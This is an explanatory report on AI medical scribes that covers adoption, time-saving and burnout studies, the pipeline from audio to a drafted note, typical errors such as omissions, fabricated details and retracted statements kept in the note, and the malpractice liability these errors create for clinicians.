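# AI scribes: documentation errors that are hard to detect, and the malpractice risk they create

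## AI scribes and the September 2026 warning

A clinical note records what the patient reported during a medical visit, what the clinician found, what the clinician thinks is wrong and what should happen next. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) names four things that depend on notes: handoffs between clinicians, billing codes, decisions about continuing care, and the medicolegal record, which lawyers and courts use when somebody disputes the treatment.

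An AI scribe, also called an ambient scribe, is software that listens to a patient visit and drafts the note. Older dictation software typed out what a doctor said to it, but a scribe works from ordinary conversation, so it also has to select what belongs in the note. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of a patient who mentions chest pain, talks about a grandchild playing soccer, and then mentions difficulty breathing. The scribe has to put the two symptoms together and leave out the soccer. Some products also suggest billing codes and draft a summary for the patient.

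KFF Health News, in *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, describes the usual process: the patient gives verbal permission, a phone records the visit, the software organizes the conversation into the sections of a note, and the doctor later reviews and signs it. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that at Stanford Health Care, the draft appears in the electronic health record (the software that holds a patient's notes, medication lists, orders and results) within minutes of the recording ending. The draft has four parts: history of the present illness, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. A further section records that the patient knew about the tool and that the clinician reviewed the text.

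When the clinician signs the draft, it becomes part of the medical record and its contents become the clinician's own. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, an article in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, states that using a scribe does not change who is responsible for the care, and that federal Medicare rules require the responsible clinician to review and sign entries in the record. Shryock (2026) reports in *Your AI scribe is saving you time* that lawyers, auditors and patients have started to read these notes closely.

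### What the experts said

On 3 September 2026 the trade publication Healthcare Dive ran an article by Michael Brady, *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*. Malpractice is care that falls below the standard of care (what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances) and injures the patient. Brady argues that scribes, which are moving from small pilots into routine use, make hard-to-detect documentation mistakes that can lead to medical errors and then to lawsuits. The clinician is responsible for the mistake even if AI drafted the note.

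Bill Satterwhite, one of three people Brady quotes by name, is a practising physician, a licensed attorney and a principal at Huron Consulting Group. His main technical point is that scribes are harder to audit than traditional software. Traditional software fails in predictable ways, so a hospital can test for the failures, but a scribe would produce two different notes if it processed the same visit twice. Satterwhite wants clinicians to treat the scribe as "a copilot, not the pilot, not autopilot".

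Jennifer Geetter, a partner at the law firm McDermott, Will & Schulte, said that when a patient says something unclear, the software settles on one reading without alerting the clinician, whereas a human scribe would be more comfortable asking. She also said that accuracy can decline over time, "like a knife that gets dull". The article cites Julie Massey, a senior partner at the healthcare consultancy Chartis, only on the software's advantages. She reported seeing "a lot of benefits in terms of work-life balance for providers".

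Brady attributes the longer list of failings to experts as a group. Scribes leave out things the patient said, get medical terms wrong, and invent details to complete a template or fill a gap. They can also miss facial expression and tone, misinterpret vague statements, omit the reasoning behind a decision, or introduce racial bias. The clinician gets no alert when any of this happens.

These are informed opinions, and none of the three experts offers a count of wrong notes or injured patients. Brady's main evidence is a comparison in which graders scored AI-written notes below notes written by clinicians. The article also reports that nearly nine in ten physicians worry about losing skills to AI. That figure, 88% in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, includes physicians who were only "mildly" concerned. Most of the worry was about trainees,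 and just 28% were very or somewhat concerned about their own skills. The 88% figure also doesn't show how carefully physicians check AI drafts.

There is some evidence against Geetter's suggestion that a scribe's performance may decline gradually. Afshar and colleagues ran a 24-week randomised trial of a scribe with 66 practitioners and saw no drift in the software's performance, according to the summary in Consultant360. One trial of that length cannot rule out slower decline or a change after a software update, but gradual decline has not been shown so far.

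Brady found no public malpractice case tied to an AI scribe. Satterwhite replied that this "doesn't mean there are zero," because lawsuits move slowly through the legal system, especially when they involve sensitive personal information, as malpractice suits do.

No such case appears to have surfaced by early December 2026 either. The lawsuits that have become public attack the recording of the visit, or what happened to the recording afterwards:

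- In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that a clinic had recorded an appointment without consent. The patient learned of the recording by reading the visit notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review, in *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.
- In April 2026 several plaintiffs filed a proposed class action against Sutter Health and two MemorialCare organisations over the recording of confidential conversations, as the law firm Alston & Bird describes.
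- In November 2026 Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reported a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital. It alleges that the hospital let its vendor, Abridge, take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products.

Physicians still worry about liability. In the American Medical Association's survey, they ranked clear liability frameworks first among seven regulatory actions that would make them trust AI more. In November 2026, the association called for federal and state laws to shield physicians when an AI product used as intended injures a patient, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *Docs' AI angst*.

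### How many clinicians use one

Published adoption figures measure different things. Brady's "more than 1 in 4 physicians" comes from the same American Medical Association survey, which 1,692 US physicians answered between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about current uses, 28% said they used AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. The same share said they used it to generate chart summaries, and Brady treats the two uses as one. A third item, which covered discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, was chosen by 30%.

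None of these items specifically measures the use of AI scribes. A physician who pastes typed notes into a chatbot to tidy them would count under the first, and one whose scribe drafts progress notes might have ticked only the third.

Early in 2026, KFF Health News reported that Kaiser Permanente provides an AI scribe to more than 25,000 doctors, advanced practice providers and pharmacists, and that health technology experts estimate a third of US providers have access to one. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites 2.5 million visits documented with scribes in one year at one integrated health system. A white paper in Risk & Insurance quotes a Medical Group Management Association survey, of uncertain date, in which 42% of medical groups used the technology. That figure does not show how many clinicians in each group used it.

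Clinicians who have access to a scribe often don't use it at every visit. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied 1,809 clinicians who had been given a scribe. Of these, 577 (about 32%) were known to use it for at least half of their visits. The real share may be higher, since usage data were missing for 452 clinicians; among those with data, it was 43%. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), physicians who had a scribe used it in roughly a third of visits. So the fact that a third of providers have access does not mean that a third of new notes began as AI drafts.

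### Why clinicians want them

The attraction of AI scribes is relief from paperwork. Rotenstein and colleagues cite a figure showing that US physicians spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every 8 hours of patient care, and work in the electronic record often runs one or two hours into the evening. Nearly half of US physicians report symptoms of burnout, which Ekstrom notes is associated with more self-reported medical errors. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News that electronic records had turned doctors into "grumpy, overworked data scribes". Hospitals also have a reason to buy scribes, because recruiting doctors is expensive. Wachter sees some health systems relaxing their demand for a strict financial return because a scribe is "part of keeping doctors happy".

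The largest study of how much time AI scribes save, by Rotenstein and colleagues, covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, subtracting the change in each outcome among the 6,772 clinicians without a scribe from the change among the 1,809 adopters. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new release of the record software.

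Adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes (about 3%) in the electronic health record per 8 scheduled patient hours, and 16.0 fewer minutes (about 10%) on documentation. Work in the record outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Adopters delivered about half a visit more per week relative to the others, worth roughly $167 a month in billing. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved more documentation time, 27 minutes, and primary care clinicians saved about as much.

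As the paper acknowledges, clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to adopt, so the adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways that the subtraction does not remove. The most reliable estimates stop about five months after adoption.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, which avoids the problem of self-selection. The trial ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025 and assigned 238 UCLA outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The first four rows below show differences from the usual-care group, with 95% confidence intervals. The last row shows the average ratings the physicians gave.

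| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing each note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Burnout and work environment score (10–50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Task load (0–400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0–4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
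| Frequency of clinically significant inaccuracies (five-point scale) | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Only Nabla saved a measurable amount of time, and the saving was small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while physicians without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster.

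Burnout scores improved by about 7% with either product, although DAX users saved no significant time. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-centre study, similarly concluded in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the minutes saved are unlikely to account fully for the change in burnout. Visits may be more pleasant when physicians don't have to type during them. Enthusiasm for the scribes may also explain some of the improvement, since the physicians knew whether they had one and rated their own burnout. Lukac and colleagues treat these results as provisional until larger trials confirm them.

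Other studies also found benefits, though the strength of their evidence varies. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson and colleagues (2025) reported that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but the study had no control group. The trial by Afshar and colleagues found less work exhaustion but no significant gain in professional fulfilment. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis of August 2026, pooled the burnout studies and found that the expected range of results for a new study still included no benefit. It rated the evidence on documentation time as low in certainty. Overall, the evidence suggests that many clinicians feel better with a scribe and save a modest amount of time, with large differences between settings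 and products.

The last row of the table matters most for malpractice. Physicians in the trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. UCLA Health lists omissions and wrong pronouns as the most common, and physicians reported one mild patient safety event. But physicians could report only the mistakes they noticed, so the survey leaves out any they missed and left in signed notes. The rating of 2.7 out of 5 also can't be converted into a number of errors per hundred notes.

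The five-centre study did not measure accuracy. Raka and colleagues find the same gap across the published deployment studies. These studies measure documentation time, workload and burnout, but not whether clinicians catch the errors in their drafts, even though the safety of AI scribes depends on clinicians doing so.

### From a mistake to a lawsuit

A mistake in a draft has to get through several stages before anyone can sue over it, so the absence of public cases reveals little about how many notes are wrong. Healthcare Dive gives the example of a scribe that omits a medicine the patient already takes. For that omission to end in court, the following would have to happen:

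1. The patient mentions the medicine during the visit, and the draft note leaves it out.
2. The clinician reviews the draft, misses the omission and signs.
3. Somebody relies on the signed note. A second doctor, seeing no sign of the medicine, prescribes a drug that interacts with it.
4. The interaction injures the patient. If the pharmacist spots the conflict first, or the patient takes both drugs without ill effect, there is no injury to sue over.
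5. The patient or the family connects the injury to the note and brings a claim. They must then show that the clinician's record-keeping fell below the standard of care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts have accepted both kinds of argument over inaccurate records, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, including where a documentation failure led to surgery on the wrong part of the body.

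## How a conversation becomes a note and where errors enter

An AI scribe is a chain of programs. As Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, each stage works only from the output of the stage before it. In the usual design, the language model that writes the note receives a transcript and no sound, so it can't go back and check a word that speech recognition got wrong. Products differ in the details, but most follow roughly these steps:

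| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Audio capture | Sound in the room | Digital audio |
| Speech recognition | Digital audio | Written words |
| Speaker attribution | Words and audio | A transcript that shows who said what |
| Drafting | The transcript and instructions on the note's format | A structured note |
| Adding data from the record (only in connected products, often during drafting) | Medication lists, results, earlier letters | A note that combines chart and conversation |
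| Delivery | The finished draft | Text that waits for the clinician's review |

Many transcription errors never reach the note. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five scribes, by Anderson and colleagues, in which 19.5% of the errors in the transcripts reached the notes. Presumably the rest were in passages that didn't matter to the note, or the surrounding words made the meaning clear. But drafting also adds new errors, so an accurate transcript does not guarantee an accurate note.

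### What the microphone captures

The microphone, often the one in the clinician's phone, turns sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Distance, noise and people talking over one another can all make the recording worse. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compared six products on simulated primary care visits. They rated all six excellent at leaving out background noise, but two performed poorly with multiple speakers and a third with interruptions.

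Even a good recording leaves out whatever nobody says aloud. If a clinician presses on a patient's abdomen and sees the patient wince, the recording won't contain that finding unless one of them mentions it. It also won't contain any reasoning the clinician doesn't voice. In *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* (2026), Sarah Townley, a doctor at Medical Protection, called gestures, facial expressions and tone of speech "key features when assessing patients". The microphone does pick up tone, but a transcript made only of words leaves it out.

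Being recorded can also change what a patient is willing to say. Some patients have told researchers that they would censor themselves, according to *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare. In *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026), epocrates advises clinicians to offer to turn the scribe off for sensitive topics.

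Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, measured what a scribe misses without video. Ten pharmacists used camera glasses to record simulated interviews about a patient's medicines, with the packages present. The team ran 100 recordings through a scribe built on Google's Gemini model, once with video and once with sound alone, and checked 2,160 items against a pharmacist's record.

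The scribe's accuracy was 98% with video and 81% without it, and video cut omissions from 358 to 10. Most of the difference came from the strength and form of each medicine, which the scribe recorded correctly 97% of the time with video and 28% without, presumably because people seldom read that part of a label aloud. Accuracy was 99% either way for the reason the patient took the medicine, which tends to come up in conversation.

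A camera would probably help less in an ordinary visit than it did in the test. Patients don't always bring their medicines, and the team had tuned its prompts for video, not for audio alone. The test covered packages and labels, so it does not show whether a scribe could record a patient's expression. Even with video, the scribe wrote 36 incorrect entries, including "nil known" for a patient allergic to prawns.

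### From sound to words

Speech recognition software matches audio to likely words. Several word sequences can fit the same sound, and the software chooses among them partly by how often such sequences occurred in its training data. This makes it less likely to choose rare words, which include many drug names.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes errors in how AI scribes recorded medications at a cardiology clinic in Amsterdam. The stomach medicine pantoprazole became *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol became a statement that the patient "reports no fun" (*lol* is Dutch for fun). The paper calls medication capture "sometimes pixel-perfect, sometimes plainly wrong", but it gives examples and no count, so it doesn't show how often these errors happen.

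Some errors read like ordinary instructions, which makes them harder to notice than nonsense. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test of ten speech recognition systems on dictated orthodontic records, in which one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

The most detailed count of transcription errors in ordinary conversation comes from *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026). They used NotebookLM, a general-purpose Google tool rather than a commercial scribe, to transcribe 12 encounters between medical students and actors playing patients. NotebookLM got 3.3% of the words wrong, about 73 in a 14-minute visit, and dropped words more than twice as often as it replaced them.

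On average, 19 errors per visit changed the meaning of a word or phrase. Medical terms accounted for 42% of these, and telling the software which terms to expect made no difference. Better audio reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

The tool got 7.2% of the patients' words wrong, compared with 1.9% of the students'. The actors playing the patients spoke only about a quarter of the words, but their speech contained more than half of the errors. This matters because patients usually supply the information about symptoms, current medicines and allergies. O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition often misses or garbles "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", either of which may be a patient's entire answer to a question about chest pain.

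### Accuracy across accents, dialects and racial groups

Speech recognition makes more errors for some groups than for others. O'Kane and colleagues report higher error rates for non-native English speakers, in multilingual settings, and for Black patients compared with white patients. The gap between Black and white patients varied by system. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) cites a study by Koenecke and colleagues in which error rates were twice as high for Black speakers.

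It is less clear how much of this gap reaches the finished note. Such research tests speech recognition and not a whole scribe, as Kuhn points out about recordings of home health visits. An Australian evaluation of scribe notes, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), found "limited evidence of bias in outputs" during a 16-week trial in outpatient clinics on the Gold Coast. The transcripts could still have been less accurate for some groups, since many transcript errors never reach a note. The experts' warning about racial bias is therefore well supported for transcription, but there is little evidence on finished notes.

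Error rates also vary between individual speakers. The three actors in Nolan and Burke's recordings all played the same case, and the error rates for their speech ranged from 4.2% to 8.7%. A hospital that tests a scribe on a few voices could easily miss a difference between groups, or see one that isn't there.

### Who said what, and in which language

The software then has to work out who was speaking. Singapore General Hospital's in-house scribe, for example, identifies the speaker and language of each word before OpenAI's GPT-4o drafts the note, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026).

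If the software assigns a sentence to the wrong person, the note can be false even if every word in the transcript is correct. Kuhn warns that the note can record a clinician's question as something the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. Nolan and Burke found about 15 errors per visit in marking where one speaker stopped and the other began, or 7.3% of all speaking turns. About five of the 15 changed the meaning.

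When an interpreter is in the room, the recording contains two versions of each statement, and they may not match. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two scribes on five scripted Spanish–English scenarios containing 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Medical students acted out the scenarios, and the team played the recordings to both scribes in August 2025. Of the 20 errors, 11 (55%) appeared in one scribe's notes and 12 (60%) in the other's.

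Most of these errors concerned the patient's words. When the interpreter misreported what the patient said, 8 of 10 errors got into the first scribe's notes and all 10 got into the second's. When the interpreter misreported what the clinician said, only 3 of 10 got into the first scribe's notes and 2 of 10 into the second's.

The scribes sometimes drew on the original speech instead of the interpreter's version, with mixed results. In one scenario, a caregiver said in Spanish that a child was wheezing, the interpreter left it out, and one scribe recorded the wheezing anyway. In another, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes stated that the patient had no black stools.

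Rabotin and colleagues counted unsupported denials like this one as interpreter errors carried into the note. Without them, the rates would be 45% and 55%. All of these percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 scripted errors.

The scoring also misses interpreter errors that don't appear in the note. A clinician advised two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes gave the correct six hours, so neither counted as containing the error. But a doctor who later read either note would not know that the patient had been given the wrong schedule.

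### Why the model fills gaps

The language model writes the note one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the transcript, the formatting instructions and the note so far. The software then adds one token and repeats the calculation until the note is complete.

Nothing in the way a model generates a note requires each statement to have a source in the transcript. If the patient's name is inaudible, the model may still have to write an opening sentence that identifies the patient. In ordinary clinical notes, that sentence almost always contains specific details and hardly ever says that the writer didn't catch the name, so a model trained on such notes will tend to supply specific details too. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, found a note that called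 a patient whose name was inaudible "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug that nobody had mentioned.

An empty template field can lead to the same behaviour. The model continues the text it is given, and after the heading "Physical examination" the most likely continuation is examination findings, whether or not anybody examined the patient. Two of the three scribes in the audit reported examination findings from telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note still described the patient's rash under physical examination. Fox and colleagues could see only the products' output, so the template's role is an inference from how language models work.

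When drafting the note, the software also condenses and rearranges what was said, which can change its meaning. In Amsterdam, a patient described having had cancer, and the cardiologist's draft note included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

Developers can reduce invention by letting the model mark information as missing. The scribe that Menz and colleagues built had this option. When they removed the video, it wrongly marked 358 items as missing but entered incorrect information for only 52. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the commercial products flagged an unknown instead of filling it in, so it isn't clear how well those products do this.

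### Chart data and delivery

A scribe with access to the electronic health record can fill some gaps with facts from the patient's chart. The Amsterdam clinic uses the scribe built into Epic, its record software. If a patient mentions a "diuretic", the draft can give the prescription on file, furosemide 20 mg once daily. Meijer and de Jong found that notes improved as the scribe had access to more of the chart. The products in the audit by Fox and colleagues had no patient records, and a name and sex from the chart would have replaced some of the details they fabricated.

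The chart can be wrong, though. If the patient stopped taking furosemide last month and nobody updated the medication list, the scribe could copy the old dose into a new note, where it would look as if it had been confirmed at the visit. The audit could not address how commercial scribes handle a conflict between the chart and the conversation.

In Amsterdam, the draft arrives within 15 to 60 seconds. The six products that Ha and colleagues compared took between 21 seconds and 1 minute 40 seconds for a 15-minute visit. Some products place the draft directly in the record, but with others the clinician has to copy and paste it and could paste it into the wrong chart.

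Information about uncertainty is usually lost by this point. Speech recognition and drafting both rely on probabilities, but the clinician receives ordinary prose, in which a near-certain word looks the same as one that was only slightly more probable than an alternative. O'Kane and colleagues list speech recognition that flags doubtful clinical terms as a possible future development. This fits Jennifer Geetter's complaint in Healthcare Dive that scribes settle unclear statements without alerting anyone. A clinician with doubts could check the audio if the product keeps it, but the Amsterdam clinic's system deletes recordings after a week.

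### A retracted splint, step by step

A scribe can make an error even when it has the right words, as one visit in the audit by Fox and colleagues shows. The clinician proposes a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately switches to a wrist brace, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One scribe's note reads "Thumb spica applied", and a second product made the same kind of mistake.

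Audio capture is unlikely to have caused the error, since the clinician spoke both the proposal and the retraction aloud. Speech recognition didn't cause it, because Fox and colleagues gave the first scribe a written transcript instead of audio, and the transcript included the retraction. With audio, speech recognition could produce the same error by dropping the word "not", and dropped words were the most common error in Nolan and Burke's transcripts. Confusion over who was speaking doesn't explain the error either, because the same clinician made both statements.

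Drafting is the only remaining step where the error could have entered. The model should have treated the second statement as cancelling the first and included only the brace in the note. Instead, the note kept the splint and recorded it as applied, though it had only been proposed. Notes often describe a splint with the phrase "thumb spica applied," which may have made the model more likely to produce it. Chart data could not have corrected the error, because the scribe had none and a chart would not yet contain a decision made seconds earlier.

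The clinician receiving the note would see only three words, with no sign that anyone had changed their mind. Sometimes the note's plan contradicted those words, which would give an attentive reader a clue. The second scribe worked from replayed audio, so its mistake could have come from either speech recognition or drafting.

Kuhn says a typical scribe error is to keep a statement in the note after the speaker has corrected it, and advises clinicians to say explicitly that the earlier version was wrong and then restate the final one. The clinician in this visit came close to doing that. All the audit's examples of this error come from this one visit, so they show that it can happen but not how often.

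### Whether two runs give two notes

According to Healthcare Dive, a scribe would produce a different note each time it processed the same visit. This can happen because language-model software often draws each token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. Suppose the correct device is a wrist brace, and the software gives "wrist brace" a 70% chance and "thumb spica" a 30% chance. About three in ten notes would then name the wrong device. Each token also affects the ones after it, so a small early difference can grow.

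A vendor can reduce this randomness or switch it off, which makes repeated notes much more alike. Notes of the same conversation therefore may not differ every time, and when they do, the difference can be in wording alone. The important measure is how often the clinical facts change between notes.

In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) ran the transcripts of 14 simulated visits through ChatGPT-4 three times each. On average, 52.9% of the expected facts were correct in all three notes, with a range from 22% to 79% across the visits. Nearly 30% were correct in only one or two of the notes, and roughly one in six were never correct. Kernberg and colleagues argue that clinicians would struggle to predict where to look for errors because the errors differed between runs.

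The test has two weaknesses as evidence about scribes in use today. ChatGPT-4 is several generations old and was not itself a commercial scribe. The three requests for each visit also ran one after another in the same chat, so the model could draw on its first note when it wrote the second and third. This may have made the notes more alike or more varied.

O'Kane and colleagues found that only 35.8% of statements were consistent across different scribes' notes of the same encounter. This figure does not measure how consistent one scribe's notes would be if it were run twice.

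Despite these caveats, the experts are right that one good note from a test visit is weak evidence that a scribe handles that kind of visit reliably. A hospital would learn more by running the same recording through the scribe several times.

### Whether accuracy declines over time

A language model does not wear out with use, although Geetter's comparison of AI scribes to a knife that gets dull suggests that it does. The numbers inside the model that determine its output stay the same until somebody changes them. Its accuracy can still shift when the clinic changes, for instance when doctors start prescribing a new drug or the hospital adopts a different template. It can also shift suddenly, for better or worse, when the vendor replaces the model or rewrites its instructions.

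Like the 24-week trial by Afshar and colleagues, a small palliative care pilot, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, found no gradual decline. Two resident doctors each used a scribe for a month, and their grades for its output did not fall significantly. A month is too short to rule out a decline, and Ekstrom expects long-term studies of scribes to take years to mature.

The effect of vendor updates is harder to measure, because people outside the company may not know when one has happened. Rabotin and colleagues warn that frequent, unannounced updates make their results harder to reproduce. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they audited, so they could identify the software only by when they collected the notes, some in June 2026 and the rest in August. A hospital without version numbers could see its error rate rise and be unable to tell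 whether the cause was an update, a change in its patients or chance.

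## The kinds of mistakes found in AI-written notes

Studies of AI scribes often sort mistakes into four classes: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. The scheme is based on *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose, Handley and colleagues, 2025), which covers chatbots for patients as well as scribes. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial scribes using these classes. Researchers and medical residents read aloud 11 scripts based on real visits, and the residents then searched the draft notes for errors.

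The last column of the table gives examples from real visits at the University of California, Davis. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians there to check drafts from their own clinics. The paper uses different headings, but many of its examples fit the same four classes.

| Class | Definition | Example from a scripted visit | Example from a real visit |
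|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Key information is missing | The ear examination doesn't specify which ear | No mention of a CT scan that the clinician discussed |
| Addition | The note contains inappropriate or irrelevant extra information | A medicine for flare-ups, though the patient mentioned no recent ones | A history of osteoporosis with no supporting evidence |
| Wrong output | The information is incorrect | Contrast dye linked to the wrong test | Electrocardiogram results reported as echocardiogram results |
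| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is correct but doesn't suit the clinical context | Too much detail about steroid injections that didn't matter | The patient's ability to use a computer |

An addition is a fabrication if nothing in the visit supports it. Some errors can fit more than one class, though. One draft at Davis listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. That could count as a wrong output, because the draft assigned a real medicine to the wrong person, or as an addition to the patient's medication list. Taylor and colleagues used a separate heading, "accidental inclusion", for real information from the visit that the scribe misattributed or included by accident.

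Mistakes of the same class can also be more or less serious. Physicians at Davis rated the potential for harm from 0 to 5, giving a 1 to a missing discussion of a supplement and a 5 to the missing CT scan.

Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest mistakes to find, because the clinician has to remember what the patient said. Additions and wrong outputs are visible on the page. AI checkers seem to have a similar weakness, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that they detect altered content far better than missing content. But mistakes on the page don't always look wrong, as many examples from the largest audit of mistakes in AI-written notes show.

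### An audit of three commercial scribes

The retracted splint and the patient named "Gemzar" come from an audit that Fox and colleagues published in August 2026. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial products, anonymized as Scribes A, B and C. Of these, 57 were recordings of UK primary care clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle.

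Scribes B and C each generated one note per consultation from replayed audio. Scribe A generated two per consultation from transcripts, using different templates. For one consultation, only Scribe C generated a note, so the total was 565 notes.

The search for errors had three stages:

1. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, compared each note with its transcript 12 times. Eleven of these passes each targeted one kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth was open to anything. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors.
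2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate. The 5,898 that it rated high or medium went forward.
3. A panel of two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, reviewed those candidates. Fox and colleagues instructed both models to reject a candidate if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled the 812 disagreements. The panel upheld 618 candidates, about one in ten.

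At least one upheld error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). The same error often turned up in several passes, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. These figures can't be used to rank the scribes, because Scribe A did not have to transcribe speech and so had fewer opportunities to make mistakes.

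Because the products had no patient records, Fox and colleagues also calculated the error rate without counting invented identities and dates. They found that 24.8% of notes still contained at least one error, but caution against expecting this rate from a scribe connected to a record. Such a scribe might avoid other mistakes too, and it might still get some names and dates wrong.

Of the 618 findings, 207 were wrong outputs, 181 were additions, 143 were omissions and 46 were irrelevant or misplaced text. The remaining 41 could not be classified. The panel upheld 6% of the candidates from the omission search and 25% of those from the fabrication search. Showing that a fact has no source in the transcript is easier than showing that a missing fact belonged in the note, so the audit probably understates omissions.

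### Whether clinicians agreed with the panel

AI models did both the searching and the judging, so Fox and colleagues had two clinicians check samples of the results. Neither clinician knew which candidates the panel had upheld. A physician coauthor agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings and rejected the other because the transcript was too uncertain. A clinician with no other role in the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample.

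The samples also included 13 candidate errors that the panel had rated as important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. This suggests that the panel rejected many real errors, which fits the team's finding that a more lenient instruction sharply raised the count.

However, the clinicians together accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with any error they were shown. The checks suggest that few of the 618 findings were false alarms, but 33 findings is a small sample, and a tougher reviewer might have rejected more.

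### Allergies and medicines

Fox and colleagues grouped similar findings into 17 clusters. They did not test which mistakes clinicians catch, so we can only infer from the form of each kind how noticeable it is. A doctor who sees the patient later and has only the note can spot a mistake if it conflicts with another part of the note or makes no medical sense. The clinician who was in the room can also compare the note with what they remember.

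The largest cluster concerns allergies and medicines, with 111 findings from 33 consultations, and all three products contributed to it. In one consultation, the clinician recommends up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day and adds "that's the full dose". Scribe B's note gives "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the maximum the clinician recommended. A later reader would have no reason to question it, since 500 mg is an ordinary dose.

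The same product invented an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, and a doctor who believed the note might withhold it. The mistake would be very hard to notice from the note because aspirin allergies do occur and the entry looks like any other.

Drug substitutions vary more in how easy they are to notice. Scribe C replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. A reader might question that if the note also said why the patient took it. Scribe C also changed Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, to cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth. Doctors prescribe antihistamines for itchy skin, so a reader could easily miss that error.

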